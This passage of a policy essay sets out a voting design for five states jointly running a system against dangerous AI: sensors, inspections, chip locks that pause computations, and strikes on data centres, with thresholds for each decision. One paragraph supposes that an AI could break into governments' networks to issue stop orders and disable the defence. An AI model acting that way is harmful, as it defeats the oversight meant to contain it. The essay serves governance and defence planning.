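The proposal lets a simple majority change the reporting requirements because it counts such changes as reversible, which is doubtful. These requirements determine what the board learns about dangerous abilities. Members could reverse a bad change once they noticed it, but weaker reporting makes them less likely to notice. The plan is also for employees of one government, who can lose their jobs, whereas states that own a system together have rival interests and nobody can dismiss them.

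### A design for five owners

Suppose the five owners, A to E, now run a system against dangerous AI. It has inspectors, sensors in large data centres, and locks on AI chips that can halt a computation, similar to hardware-enabled guarantees. Its last resort is weapons that can destroy a data centre. As before, each owner approves 90% of justified actions and 10% of unjustified ones.

| Decision | Rule | If the owners do nothing |
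|---|---|---|
| Detect | Every alarm goes to all five automatically | They all receive it |
| Inspect | One owner can demand it, and three can stop it within 12 hours | The inspection goes ahead |
| Pause a project | One owner for 24 hours, then three of five for each further 30 days | The pause ends |
| Use force | Four of five | No force |
| Stop the use of force | Two of five | The action continues |
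| Change the rules | Four of five, with six months' notice | The rules stay the same |

Detection needs no vote from the owners, because an alarm harms nobody by itself and every later decision depends on it. The data should go to all five owners at the same time, because an owner who received it first could hide an alarm about its own project. Using at least two kinds of sensor, run by different owners, would reduce the risk of a shared fault.

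If dangerous projects are rare, most alarms from a sensitive system will be false, and duty officers worn out by dismissing a hundred of them may dismiss a real one. The asteroid network limits the number of alarms by warning only when the probability of impact is above 1%. A warning system for AI can't yet do the same, because no one has an equivalent of orbital mechanics for calculating the probability of harm. Its owners would have to start with a guess and adjust it.

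As under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspections should go ahead by default, because a needless visit does little harm, and neither the accuser nor the accused would vote. If the site belongs to one of the owners, the three remaining owners would all have to agree to stop the visit. A bloc could therefore protect its own members only if it included every owner except the accuser.

Owners could spy on their rivals by demanding many inspections, because data centres hold trade secrets and the files of AI models. Using inspectors from countries with no AI industry could help, as could rules that let inspectors see how a computer is being used but not copy anything. Governments may also request too few inspections because they do not dare to accuse each other, as the unused challenge inspections of the Chemical Weapons Convention suggest. The staff should therefore also inspect sites chosen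 at random, so that a visit does not imply suspicion.

Speed matters most when ordering a pause. An attack like the one in the British test could be over before three governments had met, but one duty officer could order a pause within minutes. If any one owner could do so, the group would almost never miss a real threat. Out of 100 false reports, the owners would order about 41 one-day pauses but extend perhaps one, since an extension needs three votes. These pauses are acceptable because they give the owners time to look at the evidence, and a project can usually resume from a saved copy.

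It would be less tolerable if A ordered a new pause every morning to hold back a competitor. The owners could require a second owner's support for another pause at the same site within six months, and make the owner that ordered a pause pay for it if the others did not extend it. But A might be willing to pay to delay a rival by a day at a critical moment. Requiring two owners to order any pause would make such abuse harder and cut mistaken pauses to 8%, but each pause would have to wait for a second government to agree. The choice between a threshold of one and a threshold of two depends on whether the owners fear each other or the AI more.

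Using force should require four of the five owners to agree, because no later vote can undo an attack on a data centre. This threshold prevents a bloc of three from using the weapons, and very few false reports would lead to an attack. However, the owners would fail to approve force against 8% of real threats, or 34% if one owner always refused. The pause makes these failures less dangerous, because the owners can keep a project's chips locked while they argue. If the site belongs to one of the owners, that owner has no vote and all four others must agree.

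The owners are most likely to need force where an order to pause does not work. A government or gang that runs a dangerous model on chips without locks will ignore the order, so the slowest decision rule applies when delay does the most harm. Lowering the threshold for force from four votes to three would help, but it would also let a bloc of three owners bomb its competitors. If one owner had nuclear weapons, attacking it would be dangerous even if the other four agreed. Even a successful attack might achieve little if someone had already copied the model.

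Letting any single owner call off an attack helps prevent needless attacks, which are much worse than delays, but it also lets an adversary switch the defence off by capturing one member. The adversary could bribe or threaten that member's government, or break into the system through which it sends its orders. If each of five owners independently had a 5% chance of being under someone else's control, the chance that at least one was would be 23%, while the chance that at least two were would be only 2.3%.

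Two votes are also the natural threshold for stopping an attack, because starting one takes four of the five owners, and if two change their minds, only three still support it. Two owners could already have prevented the attack, so the right to stop it gives them little extra power. It does let them bargain at a better moment, when their partners' aircraft are already in the air. The 2.3% figure assumes that attackers capture owners independently. An AI that can break into one government's network may well break into a second that uses the same software, so the owners should send stop orders through different equipment and confirm them by voice.

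The right to stop should cover only the use of force. Switching off the sensors or the chip locks would disable the whole defence, so it should count as a change to the rules. Even two votes might be too few to stop an asteroid deflection, because stopping halfway can leave the asteroid heading for another country.

Changing the rules requires four votes, the same number as using force, so three owners could not first lower the threshold for force and then attack. The six months' notice prevents a panicked change during a crisis and gives an outvoted owner time to object or leave. WHO's method, which lets each country reject an amendment for itself, would not work here, because a country that rejected a limit on AI would become the obvious place to build what the others had banned, whereas rejecting a health rule mainly weakens the response to disease.

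If the computing power needed for a given AI ability falls to a sixth each year, a fixed limit becomes about 2.4 times looser while the owners wait six months. The technical staff should therefore be able to tighten the limits immediately, by up to a factor of ten, with the change standing until three owners vote to reverse it. Unlike the 30-day emergency changes in the MIRI draft treaty, these changes would stay in force if the owners deadlocked, but they would give a great deal of power to whoever appoints the staff.

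The fifth owner has the best reason to refuse this rule, because the other four could wait out the notice period and then remove its protections one by one, including its vote. Requiring all five votes to change membership or voting rights, and four for everything else, would protect its place in the group without letting one owner block other corrections. A country that expects to be outvoted may still decline to join, and the system could not then lock that country's chips without its consent.
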